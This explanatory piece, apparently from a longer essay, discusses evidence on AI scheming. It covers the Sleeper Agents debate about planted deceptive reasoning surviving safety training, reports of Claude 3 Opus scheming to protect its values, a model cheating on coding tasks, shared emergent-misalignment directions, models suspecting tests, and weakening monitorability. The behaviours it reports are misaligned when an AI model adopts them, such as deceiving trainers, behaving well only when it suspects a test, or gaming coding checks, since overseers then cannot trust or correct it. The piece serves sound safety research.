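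Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was too strong but still considered the study by far the strongest evidence. He pointed out that the models reasoned deceptively during safety training while giving answers that the training rewarded. The reasoning survived, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made it more deceptive. Turner replied that the experimenters had still planted this reasoning, and he gave more weight to evidence that training on instructions generalises well.

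In terms of conditional complexity, the two were discussing different starting points. Once a network contains a deceptive routine, keeping it requires no change, so the question is how complex a change is needed to remove it. An argument that training will produce schemers has to start from a pretrained network without the routine and compare how complex a change is needed to add it with how complex a change is needed to make the network aligned. *Sleeper Agents* bears on whether a schemer would last, and much less on whether one would arise.

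Later cases depend less on planted behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris mention that Claude 3 Opus schemes to protect values related to animal welfare in some situations and long-run harmlessness in others, though it rarely schemes in general. They also describe a model, produced by Anthropic's researchers under fairly natural conditions, that tries to cheat on coding tasks but behaves well in conversation. These cases address Turner's objection more directly. They also show that a model can scheme in one context without having the single long-term goal that Hubinger's simplicity argument assumed.

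### Whether different models share a language

If every capable network organised its concepts the same way, that shared organisation would be a natural reference machine. Some evidence that they do comes from fine-tuned versions of one model. Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction for misalignment from each version's activations and found the directions very similar, even though the training data differed. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of data. In the table, a similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

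| Base model | Fine-tuning data compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

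Removing the misalignment directions confirmed that they differ. Olmo fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code version raised it to 15.3%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that the mechanisms partly overlap. Three *attention heads*, the components that move information between words, mattered in several fine-tuned versions, and activations from one version could partly replace those from another.

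All of these versions inherited their concepts from the same pretrained network, so they were unusually likely to share a language. Models from different families may have less in common. When Li and colleagues instructed models to act evil, harmfulness increased with distance from the fine-tuning data in Gemma (a correlation of 0.69) but decreased with distance in Olmo (−0.66). Mingard's image classifiers also ranked functions differently depending on their architecture.

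Wentworth and David Lorell have worked out when a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. Suppose two models make the same predictions about a pair of observations but explain them with different internal variables, L and M. L is *redundant* if we can work out its value from either observation alone. M is a *mediator* if, once we know M, learning one observation doesn't help us predict the other. If L is redundant and M is a mediator, then M determines L. Given M, the two observations are independent, yet we can work out the same value of L from either one, which is possible only if M fixes that value. If L and M are each both redundant and a mediator, each determines the other.

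The bias of a coin nearly meets both conditions. Either of two long runs of tosses reveals the bias almost exactly, and someone who already knows it learns nothing about one run from the other. Any model that fully accounts for the connection between the runs must therefore represent the bias in some form.

It is less clear that the goals in the scheming debate qualify. What the trainers want differs from what they reward only in rare cases, so the difference can't be detected from most observations, and the redundancy condition fails. The result also guarantees that a translation exists but not that it is short, so the dictionary a direct translator needs could still take more bits than a model of people.

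### Models that suspect a test

Much of the evidence about what post-training produces comes from observing how models behave, and this evidence is weaker when models suspect they are being tested. For example, a schemer that suspects a test in 95% of cases might misbehave only in the other 5%.

Each clean result then multiplies the odds that the model is a schemer by 0.95, a reduction of about 0.07 bits. Offsetting a 50-bit advantage in the prior would take nearly 700 clean results, even if the cases were independent. If the model suspected a test every time, no number of clean results would lower those odds.

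Developers can also read a model's written reasoning or have another model review its actions. When the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests new models before release, it tracks the properties that make such monitoring possible. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of these properties are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, states that some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers had anticipated.
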